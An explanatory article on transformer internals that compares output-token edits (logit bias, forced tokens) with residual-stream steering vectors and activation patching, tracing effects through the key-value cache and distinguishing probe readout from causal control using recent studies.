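# Readout and control in transformers: why editing output tokens often fails to steer text and editing the residual stream can succeed

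## How a language model produces a token, and where one can intervene

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Tokens are the units of text the model handles, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To write a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers with a particular way of passing information between them.

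Someone can change the text a trained model produces without retraining it or rewording the prompt. They can intervene at the end of the computation, where the probabilities come out, by banning a word, making it more likely or inserting it by hand. They can also intervene in the middle, by editing the long lists of numbers from which the model later computes the probabilities. Whether editing these numbers gives better control, and why it would, depends on what the model has already computed by the time it produces the probabilities.

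### From prompt to token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts see inside a model, uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. Tokens don't always match words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

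The model looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. From then on every position in the text has a running vector of its own, called the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose dimensions appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this vector has 2,880 entries and passes through 36 layers. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention part computes its addition from the residual streams at the current and all earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, uses the current position alone. Write h(ℓ, i) for the residual stream at position i as it enters layer ℓ. The equations in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) then come to

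h′(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ, i) + Attn(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, i))

h(ℓ+1, i) = h′(ℓ, i) + MLP(h′(ℓ, i))

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added, and as the channel through which all layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. In this account, attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. It moves information only forwards, because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. In the example, the model predicts the next word at "of", so anything it has computed at the tokens of "Colosseum" has to reach that position through attention.

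After the last layer the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score z(w) for each vocabulary token w. In gpt-oss-120b there are 201,088 of them. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u

The program then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to p, which is called sampling. If it picks "Rome", "Rome" becomes the input at the next position and the procedure repeats.

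Each of those 201,088 scores is a weighted sum of the same 2,880 numbers in the residual stream, after a rescaling step. So the residual stream already contains whatever the model has computed about the next token before any logit exists. It also contains information that is not a prediction of the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work that recovered the grammatical structure of a sentence, or the truth of a statement, from residual streams.

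### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all positions of the prompt in parallel before it generates anything. In decoding, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time.

Attention links the two. At each layer, every position computes a key and a value from its residual stream. A later position compares a vector of its own, the query, with the earlier keys; the match decides how much of each earlier value it takes in. Since no position has access to later ones, keys and values never change once the model has computed them, and the serving software keeps them in a key-value cache. In a notation close to that of *PrefillShare* (2026), with F for one run of the model and C for the cache:

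prefill: (y₁, C) = F(prompt, empty cache)

decoding: (yₜ, new entries) = F(yₜ₋₁, C), after which the new entries join C

Prefill produces the first token of the answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) explains that the last prompt position predicts this token, which becomes an input only after it is sampled. An edit that starts with the first decoding step therefore cannot change the first token, "Rome".

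*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the number of values the cache holds for each token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension. (A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer.) For gpt-oss-120b, this is 2 × 36 × 8 × 64, or 36,864 numbers per token. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama-type model, the cache for a 128,000-token prompt takes up roughly 40 GiB. By comparison, a token sampled from gpt-oss-120b is one of 201,088 possibilities, which is less than 18 bits of information.

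This contrast is a large part of why intervening inside the model looks more effective, though it slightly overstates the cache's importance. In an ordinary run, the model could recompute everything in the cache from the text so far, and the cache only saves that work. It can contain something that the text alone would not produce only after someone has edited a residual stream.

### Four interventions and their formulas

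A logit edit adds a number to the scores just before sampling:

z(w) ← z(w) + b(w)

OpenAI offers this to developers as logit bias, which its reference pages define as adding b, a number between −100 and 100, to a token's logit. By the softmax formula, adding b to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against all other tokens combined by exp(b). A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to about 94 per cent. A bias of −100 effectively bans the token. This is a static logit edit because the same biases apply at every step, whatever the text is about. More elaborate methods recompute b from the context.

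Two examples from OpenAI's help page show that banning a word can either preserve the content of a text or change it. If "pot" is banned in a sentence about making soup, the model may write "saucepan" instead, expressing the same content with other tokens. In an earlier version of the page, OpenAI banned "time" after "Once upon a", and the model continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from Poe's "The Raven", instead of beginning a fairy tale.

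A forced token skips the distribution altogether. The program sets

yₜ ← c

for a token c of its own choosing, whatever probability c had. A bias of +100 has nearly the same effect. At the next step the model takes c as input and looks up the same embedding as it would for a c that it had sampled, so nothing in the input marks the token as foreign. Logit edits and forced tokens together make up the output-token interventions.

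The other two act on the residual stream. A steering vector v is a fixed direction, which the program adds at some layer ℓ and position i with a strength α:

h(ℓ, i) ← h(ℓ, i) + α·v

The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered vector. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, treats everything from that point up to the logits as one function G, so the steered logits are G(h + αv). For small α, the change in the logits is approximately α·J·v, where J is the matrix of derivatives of G at the current h, and the error grows at most with the square of α. Because J depends on h, and therefore on the context, the same steering vector can raise the logits of different tokens in different sentences, which a static logit edit cannot do. The approximation also gives a first reason for caution about large α, because the effect at small α becomes a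 less reliable predictor as α increases.

An activation patch replaces the vector instead of adding to it:

h(ℓ, i) in the target run ← h(ℓ, j) from the source run

Activation patching takes three runs. The source run processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its residual-stream vectors. The target run processes the Colosseum prompt normally and gives "Rome". The third run processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one saved vector in place of the model's own. When Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector from the token "Tower" and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the prediction changed to "Paris". In that context, that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. However, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that edits of this kind, which replace a whole state, can locate where something important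 is carried but cannot identify which feature of the state matters. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

The formula alone does not fully specify either kind of residual-stream intervention. Huang asks that a comparison also specify the layers and token positions at which the edit runs. Adding the same vector v at the last prompt position, at every prompt position, or at each new position during decoding gives three different experiments, because each changes a different set of cache entries.

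### Where steering vectors come from, and what probes measure

The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Collect texts that show some property and texts that do not, run the model on both sets, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h over texts with the property) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Cai and colleagues built one such vector for writing in lowercase. They took 1,014 ordinary questions and made two prompts from each, the question alone and the question followed by an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". Both prompts share the question's subject, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving whatever the instruction changed. The hope is that adding this difference to a prompt without the instruction will still produce lowercase answers.

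Contrastive steering methods differ mainly in the data they use and where in the model they intervene. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common ones. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention modifies the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the full residual stream. If no matched texts exist, researchers often subtract the average activation over the entire dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

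The vector v may contain more than the intended property, because the subtraction keeps everything that differs systematically between the two sets. In the lowercase example, the prompts in one set are also longer and end in a command, so part of v may represent the presence of an instruction. A standard control, used in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), is to add a random vector of the same length. This separates the effect of v's direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all, but it does not separate lowercase from the presence of an instruction.

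A probe changes nothing in the model. It is a small classifier or regression that someone trains to predict a property from the residual stream. For a yes-or-no property, the simplest probe computes

P(yes) = σ(w·h + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant c. If the probe predicts well on examples it has not seen, the residual stream contains the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The logit lens is a relative of the probe that needs no training: it applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate layer. On the "Tower" vector of the patching example it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

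Both give a readout, a quantity from which one can tell the value of some variable. A quantity gives control if setting it changes later behaviour in the intended way. The "Tower" vector gave both, since "Paris" could be read from it and moving the vector changed the answer. A quantity can also give one without the other, as with an agent's upcoming action in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026).

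### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The case for intervening inside the model usually rests on the idea of a plan, an internal state about later text that forms before that text and helps cause it. If such a state exists, it already favors certain later text when someone intervenes at the output. But this claim has two possible meanings, which need different evidence.

The strong form of the claim is that prefill determines the answer and the logits only express it. Changing an output token would then change the text but not the underlying answer. The weak form is that an edit further upstream reaches more of the later computation than an edit at the output. This can be true regardless of when the answer is determined, and even if there is no plan.

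The weak form of the claim nearly follows from the architecture. A vector added at layer 10 passes through every later layer and affects the keys and values that later positions use, while a logit edit affects the rest of the text only through the token that the program picks. Whether the vector's broader effect is useful remains an open question, because an edit that changes more of the computation can also damage more of it.

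The architecture gives no such support to the strong form, and sampling limits it further. When two answers are sampled from the same prompt, the prefill is identical for both, so any difference between them must come from the sampled tokens. Prefill can therefore have settled only what all such answers have in common, which may well include the city where the Colosseum stands but much less plausibly includes the third paragraph of an essay.

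A direct test must change only prefill. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removes a layer's contribution while the model processes the prompt and restores it for decoding. If later tokens change, the model was still using what that layer wrote during the prompt. Even a large effect would not establish the strong form, because a state can influence an answer without determining it. The strong form also requires evidence that decoding does not revise what prefill produced. A plan that forms halfway through the answer would be evidence against the strong form but not the weak form.

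## How far each kind of edit can travel

Only the token just produced and the key-value cache carry over from one step of a language model's answer to the next, so any edit must affect later text through them. A logit edit can do this only by changing the token, while an edit to the residual stream can also change the cache. How much of the cache it changes depends on how many layers are above the edit.

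### The text path and the cache path

Suppose the model outputs the token yₜ at step t. A logit edit b comes too late to change the cache, because the model has already computed the keys and values for this step. That leaves one route:

text path: b → zₜ → yₜ → all later tokens

An edit to the output probabilities, however large, has no effect on anything that follows if the program still picks the token it would have picked without the edit.

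An edit to the residual stream at position i, where it enters layer ℓ, can also change the next token, but it has a second route. Layer ℓ computes a key K(ℓ, i) and a value V(ℓ, i) from the edited vector, and the layers above compute theirs from what the edited vector has turned into. Later positions j take these in through attention:

cache path: h(ℓ, i) + αv → K(m, i) and V(m, i) for m ≥ ℓ → h(m+1, j) for j > i → later logits

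The changed vectors at position j produce changed keys and values from layer ℓ+1 upwards. The effect therefore spreads to later positions and higher layers. At later positions, the residual stream up to the input of layer ℓ stays the same unless the tokens change.

The effect of an edit repeated at every decoding step accumulates through the KV cache, because each new position gets its own copy of αv and also attends to the earlier edited positions. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) calls this amplification and attributes unstable steering to it. The paper's method instead changes only the cached keys and values at one prompt position, once after prefill, and the model then generates as usual.

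The text path also uses the cache, because yₜ gets its own keys and values, but the model would compute those for that text anyway. The cache path is the rest of the change, which would disappear if someone deleted the cache and ran the same text through the unedited model.

For an edit at a single step, the difference also shows up in the probabilities. Let c be the token at that step and r some continuation after it. Then

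with a logit edit: P(c, r) = p_b(c) · P(r | c)

with a residual-stream edit: P(c, r) = p_v(c) · P_v(r | c)

where the subscript marks what the edit has changed. The logit edit changes how often each token c occurs, but what tends to follow each c stays the same. The residual-stream edit can change both.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a number between 1 and 30. The model writes "17" as "1" and then "7". A logit edit on the first digit can make the numbers from 11 to 19 more or less likely, but it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds of 17 against 15 don't change.

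Huang and Liu's own edit instead raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29 at the last position before the answer, which added a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. They switched the edit off before the model processed the first digit. Both runs produced "1", but the unedited run continued with "7" and the edited run with "5". At that second step, the text was the same in both runs and no edit was active, so only the cache could account for the difference. Huang and Liu also found part of the route by which the edit affected the second digit. When they replaced the output of one attention head in layer 33 while the model processed the "1", the answer went back to 17. Replacing the outputs of that layer's other heads together did the same.

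They had picked a favourable prompt, on which 17 and 15 were already close. On a held-out prompt, the same edit still shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed 17. Only one of twelve new wordings met their criteria for the downstream test, and the answer stayed 17 on that one too. So the cache path exists, but in this case its effect was small, enough to change the answer when the two numbers were nearly tied.

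The limit on logit edits is also narrower than it looks. It holds for an edit at one step. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, and a logit edit that may depend on all the text so far can set each of these to anything. For any steered model there is therefore a series of logit edits that produces exactly the same distribution over texts:

b(w) = log p_v(w | text so far) − log p(w | text so far)

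This isn't a practical way to steer, since computing b requires running the steered model. But it shows that the two kinds of edit can produce the same texts. After a residual-stream edit, the model's remaining layers compute which tokens to favour in each context, whereas with a logit edit, something outside the model has to do that at every step.

### A vector added after the last layer is a logit edit

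If no layers remain above the edit, this advantage is gone. Let h be the residual stream at the current position after the last layer. Most current models divide it by its root mean square, multiply each entry by a learned weight (the list g below) and apply the unembedding matrix W:

z = W(g ⊙ h) / rms(h)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Adding αv to h gives

z′ = s·z + (α / rms(h + αv)) · W(g ⊙ v), with s = rms(h) / rms(h + αv)

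The term W(g ⊙ v) contains one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the same at every step, and only their strength varies, through the normalisation. The factor s multiplies all the original logits, which has the same effect as changing the sampling temperature. The edit is therefore a nearly static logit edit. It does not change the cache, because no layers remain to compute keys or values from the edited vector.

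Adding a vector v at this point can produce only a small part of all possible logit biases, because v has far fewer entries than there are logits. For example, it generally can't ban one token and leave all the others untouched, which is easy to do by editing the logits directly.

The later an edit is made to the residual stream, the fewer layers it can affect. In gpt-oss-120b, an edit to the input of layer 1 can change the keys and values of all 36 layers at that position. An edit to the input of layer 19 can change those of the last 18 layers, and an edit to the input of layer 36 can change only those of the last layer. In this sense, the difference between editing the residual stream and editing the logits is one of degree.

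Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, prove a sharper version for edits to the prompt. If someone edits the residual stream after the last layer at every prompt position and leaves the stored keys and values unchanged, only the edit at the final prompt position can matter, and only for the first token of the answer. The model predicts that token from the final prompt position. It predicts every later token from the position of an answer token, which nobody has edited and which attends to the unchanged cache. The proof holds the earlier answer tokens fixed. In free generation, a different first token can change everything after it, but that effect travels through the text.

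In the same paper, Ding and colleagues tested how the depth of an edit affects its success. To replace worked examples in prompts, they trained two vectors and added them to the prompt's input embeddings. One goes on the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The other goes on the rest of the prompt, including the question and, for models that take images, the image. With LLaVA-Interleave-7B, which takes images, accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures rose from 27.65 to 76.07 per cent. They then tried adding the same two vectors after progressively later layers. In all four combinations they plotted, the input was the best place or tied for best, and the gain shrank with depth. When the vectors were added after the last layer, performance in two of the four fell below that of the model without vectors.

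This fits the proof, but reach probably doesn't fully explain the decline. The vectors were trained for the input, and a vector that works with the input embeddings may not work at layer 20. A fair comparison of depths requires training a separate vector for each.

Ding and colleagues also measured how each vector changed the residual stream at the final prompt token. Most of the change from the vector added to that token and the answer cue was the same for all prompts, and this vector alone got the model to answer in the right format. The other vector was also fixed, but the change it added became specific to each prompt from the middle layers on, because the layers above the edit combined it with each question and picture.

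They also prove that, for very small edits and under a technical condition on the layers, the effect of any later-layer edit to the prompt on the first answer token can be reproduced by an edit at an earlier layer. The matching early edit differs for each prompt and each token, while a steering vector is the same everywhere, so this result is not an argument for always editing early.

### Separate vectors trained for each layer

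Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a separate vector for each layer. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. In each run, they added one vector to the output of one layer and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then sampled answers to six mathematics benchmarks and measured the mean accuracy.

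| Where the vector enters | Layers whose keys and values it can change | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | – | 14.3 |
| After layer 27, the last | 0 | 29.4 |
| Inside layer 27, between attention and MLP | 0 | 38.8 |
| After layer 26 | 1 | 36.9 |
| After layer 23 | 4 | 20.9 |
| After layer 14 | 13 | 40.0 |
| After layer 0 | 27 | 35.1 |
| One vector after every layer | 27 | 42.9 |

By the equation above, the vector after layer 27 has to be a logit edit, and Sinii and colleagues could say which one. Of all the tokens in the vocabulary, it pointed most nearly towards "To". They added it at every step, but it raised probabilities mostly at the first token of the answer, where it made the model more likely to begin with "To". When they removed the vector and simply put "To" at the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector had achieved.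 One opening word was therefore worth a good deal here, and its benefit reached the rest of the solution through the text. (What a forced token can achieve is a subject for a later section.)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector also made "Step" more likely in the same position, but the effect was weaker. When the model always took its most likely token, putting the word "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed the later steps, because it is the same at every token position.

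Vectors at earlier layers had a different effect from the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues compared the average shift each vector produced in the residual stream after the last layer. The shifts from layers 0 to 26 all pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between any two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The shift from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. The vector after layer 26 also made "To" more likely, but in addition it favoured words that continue a calculation over words that end it, and it favoured the line breaks and comment signs that often come before a block of working.

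Judging by the table, the cache is not the main reason for the middle layers' advantage over the last one. A vector added between the last layer's attention and its MLP enters after the model has computed that layer's keys and values, so it leaves no more trace in the cache than a logit edit does. Yet it reached 38.8 per cent, more than nine points above the vector added after the last layer and close to the best single layers. Only one MLP separates the two places. That MLP turns a fixed vector into a push that depends on the context, and in this experiment the dependence on context accounts for most of the middle layers' advantage. Sinii and colleagues also added their vectors at every step, so the edits relied less on the cache to preserve their effect than an edit that stops before the answer starts would.

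The number of layers above an edit limits what the edit can influence but doesn't predict how well it will work. The vector after layer 0 could change almost the whole cache but gave lower accuracy than the one after layer 14. The vectors after layers 23 and 24 did much worse than their neighbours, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to the normalisation at the entrance of layer 25.

### Holding the text fixed

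In an ordinary steering experiment, an edit to the residual stream can affect later output through both the cache and the words the model writes, so researchers can't tell how much the cache contributed. To separate the two effects, they have to edit the residual stream while keeping the text the same.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of this kind, a control experiment in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models a question and a false claim, such as that the poster artist George Auriol worked in London (the correct answer is Paris). The model reasoned in its own words, wrote "Final answer:" and then gave its answer. They also gave models sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and asked whom or what the pronoun referred to. The main models were Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B.

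For the edit they needed a vector that stood for the answer the model had not chosen. They took residual-stream vectors from the model's own reasoning and inserted each into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. If the model then talked about London, they counted the vector as encoding London. They chose a position in the first half of the reasoning where some layer encoded the rejected answer and no layer encoded the chosen one. From there on, they added this vector h′ to the residual stream at every tenth token, in the same layer, and rescaled the result to its original length:

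h ← (h + αh′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖

They stopped before the words "Final answer:", so the position that predicts the answer was never edited itself.

When the model generated text freely, the intervention flipped the final answer in 28 per cent of cases on average, and 94 per cent of the texts remained coherent. Random noise of the same size flipped 4.6 per cent of answers, and a vector from a position unrelated to either answer flipped 6.5 per cent. As a control, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues repeated the intervention but forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word up to the start of the answer. The answer still flipped in 19 per cent of cases.

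In those cases every visible word was the same as in the run that had led to the other answer, so the difference could only have come through the keys and values at the edited positions. The flip rate was about two thirds of the rate with free text, so the cache path had a substantial effect for this edit. The two rates don't show exactly how much each path contributed, because the paths may reinforce each other. The paper also reports no noise control with the text held fixed. In the other 81 per cent of cases the original answer survived. The edit ran throughout the reasoning, during decoding, so the result doesn't show that anything had been settled in prefill.

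Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured both paths in the same conversations. They built a steering vector from the difference between passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. A model then described two places with meaningless names, "Zone K7" and "Zone M2" for example, six times each. They steered it while it processed and described one zone and not the other. Finally, with all steering off, they asked in which zone it would like to continue. Their measure was the margin

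m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

They computed m twice for each conversation, once with the cache from the steered run and once with the cache from running the same text without steering. The second value measures the effect of the words alone. The difference between the two values is the cache path defined above. In OLMo-2-32B, the model they examined most closely, both effects grew with steering strength. Pleasant steering produced more pleasant descriptions, which alone made the model favour the zone, and the steered cache added to that preference.

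To check whether the cache had only amplified words written by a steered model, Berg and Kaiser ran a second version in which the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. They applied the vector only while building the cache from the finished text. The effect was about as large as in the first version. It appeared in five of the seven open models they tested and was much smaller for random vectors of the same length. Negative steering of the cache could even make the model disfavour a zone that it had described more favourably in its own text. They found no consistent pattern when they separated the contributions of keys and values.

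In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to expect such effects everywhere. They added a steering vector for a concept, such as death or programming, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With just the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. The edit was the same in both cases, so whether the trace it left in the first exchange's cache had a strong effect or almost none depended on what else the prompt contained.

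The cache's influence also depends on training. Berg and Kaiser ran the same steered conversations through four successive training stages of OLMo-2-32B, with the same vector at the same positions. In the base model, which has learned only to predict text, the cache had little influence on the choice of zone. Its influence grew mainly when the developers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. The architecture and the route from the edited positions to the final choice were the same at every stage.

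## When something can be read but not steered

An edit to the residual stream at an early layer can affect much of the later computation, but someone still has to decide which vector to add. People often choose the direction that a readout uses to detect a property. This often fails because moving the activations along that direction doesn't change the property.

### Readout and control defined

Let V be a variable in which texts can differ, such as their language, and let q be some quantity in the model, such as a projection w·h of the residual stream. Let f be a fixed function that predicts V from q. Take an English text x and its French version x′, and write π(h) for the distribution of the model's later output given the residual stream h. Readout and control then become

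readout: f(q(x)) ≈ V(x) for new texts x

control: π(h(x) with q set to q(x′)) ≈ π(h(x′))

The second line requires the edited model to behave as it would have on the French text, which is a stricter condition than a large effect. Most experiments check only whether the behaviour moves in the intended direction, and by more than it does with a random vector.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, measures steerability in much the same way, by the distance between the two distributions. It also distinguishes two kinds of readout. A variable is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples like those in training. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it correctly after someone changes the part of the input the variable depends on. A probe that relies on a correlated property can pass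 the weak test but fail the strong one.

Neither readout nor control implies the other. Suppose an early layer writes the language of the text into the residual stream twice, in two different directions, and later layers use only one of them. A probe works equally well on both copies, but editing the unused copy doesn't change the output. Conversely, if activations on ordinary text never vary along some direction, a probe can't predict anything from it, but adding a vector along it may still affect later layers.

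### Directions that measure and directions that intervene

Even when later layers use a variable, the best direction for measuring it can differ from the best direction for changing it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked this out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* for the residual stream after the last layer, where the logit of a word w is the dot product h·u(w) of the residual stream h and the word's unembedding vector u(w).

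Suppose the next word must be "king" or "queen". The log-odds of "queen" are then h·(u(queen) − u(king)), so the difference between the two unembedding vectors is the direction that measures gender. If the same direction works for "man" and "woman" and other such pairs, gender has a measuring direction, m(gender). An intervention direction v must raise the odds of the female word, so v·m(gender) > 0. It must also not change any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language, so v·m(language) = 0. A vector v can meet both conditions without being equal to m(gender).

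A residual stream with only two entries is enough to show the difference. Let the vocabulary contain four words, with the unembedding vectors

king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1), reine (2, 1)

The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders. Gender is therefore measured by (1, 0), the first entry of h. A vector that changes gender and nothing else must be at right angles to (1, 1), which gives (1, −1). Starting from h = (−1, −1), the softmax gives these probabilities, in per cent:

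| Edit | king | queen | roi | reine | Female in total | French in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 24 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 12 |
| Add 2 × (1, 0), the measuring direction | 13 | 37 | 13 | 37 | 73 | 50 |
| Add 2 × (1, −1), the intervention direction | 24 | 64 | 3 | 9 | 73 | 12 |

A female word is equally likely after either edit. But editing along the measuring direction also makes French about four times as likely, because French words have a larger first entry too. The intervention direction, in turn, is a poor probe for gender. If the text changes from English to French with no change in gender, h moves along (0, 1), and its projection on (1, −1) falls as if the text had become more male.

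Park and colleagues also show how to turn the measuring direction into the steering direction, by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. For the four words above, this gives (4, −4), the correct steering direction. They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king", but not those of "King" relative to "king".

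However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs hold only for the last layer. That is the only layer where adding a vector amounts to a nearly static logit edit. The survey also reports later criticism of part of the evidence. Park and colleagues found that independent concepts are nearly at right angles under their corrected geometry, but random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

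For the middle layers, the best evidence is an experiment. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions for the same concept:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, the usual steering vector, and Σ describes how much the residual stream varies among texts of the same class. With a large λ, the formula gives the plain difference of means. With a small λ, it corrects for that variation, as a good probe does. Suppose entry a of the residual stream contains the concept plus some noise, and entry b contains the same noise alone. The best probe is a − b, because the subtraction removes the noise. But a steering vector copied from this probe would change b as well as a, even though the concept affects only a.

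Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that none would appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, this held in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

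Steering with a difference of means therefore avoids part of the problem. But the directions in this experiment come from a formula, and a probe trained in the ordinary way may learn yet another direction.

### Variables that a probe finds and an edit doesn't move

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) steered with a difference of means and still got almost no effect. They used the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper and less after they have settled it. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or settled. From 756 pairs, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

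The direction was a good readout. The prompt with the settled outcome had the larger projection in 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, and in 81 per cent of pairs of casino and investment prompts that ended in a request for a decision. Walsh and Barkett then added the direction at the last token while Gemma answered 648 such prompts with a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at the four strengths pointing towards "settled". It also rose by 12 francs at the one strength pointing towards "open", where control would have lowered it. The median change was zero at all five strengths.

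The result is less clear than it looks, because even a perfect edit might hardly change Gemma's wager. By the definition above, a perfect edit would have the same effect as changing the prompt itself from open to settled, and there is some reason to suspect that this effect is small. Across the 25 models whose unsteered answers Walsh and Barkett analysed, wagers did depend on how the prompt described the outcome, but not in the way the human effect predicts. Within matched pairs of prompts, the distance between the two prompts along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers.

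Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task where the correct computation is known. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They probed for depth, the number of brackets currently open. In their basic model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. In four harder versions of the task, the probe accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variation in depth. Yet removing the depth direction from the residual stream in those four models didn't lower accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

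Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner, by contrast, reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random link. This shows that the models rely on the link between the two brackets. It is less surprising that they didn't need depth, because the number of open brackets doesn't determine which type to close.

Sharma and colleagues also probed for the distance between brackets in the tree of nested pairs, and removed that information in the same way. Removing the two directions the probe found most informative from the residual stream had no effect, whereas removing two random directions lowered performance by 20 points on average.

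*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a similar contrast in a full-sized model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step it reasoned in text and then chose left, right, up or down. A non-linear probe used the residual stream at the last twelve or so reasoning tokens to predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.771. A baseline using only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, so much of the probe's performance was possible without access to the model's internals.

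Edits at the same tokens rarely produced the intended action. Adding a direction associated with one action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as adding a random vector of the same length did. Copying a small set of directions from a run with a different preferred action never produced that run's action. Copying the whole state at those tokens produced that action in 20.8 per cent of cases.

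In this experiment, changing the text worked far better than changing the residual stream. The researchers added a sentence to the reasoning stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. This switched the model's preference every time when it gave less than 70 per cent probability to the action it would eventually take, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when it gave 95 per cent or more.

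But the probe predicted how strongly the model preferred some action, whereas the edits tried to change which action it preferred. The probe's target is the same for an 80 per cent preference for "left" as for an 80 per cent preference for "up". The experiment therefore shows that a place in the model can contain a lot of information about a decision and still be a poor place to change it, but it doesn't show that a decoded variable failed to steer the model.

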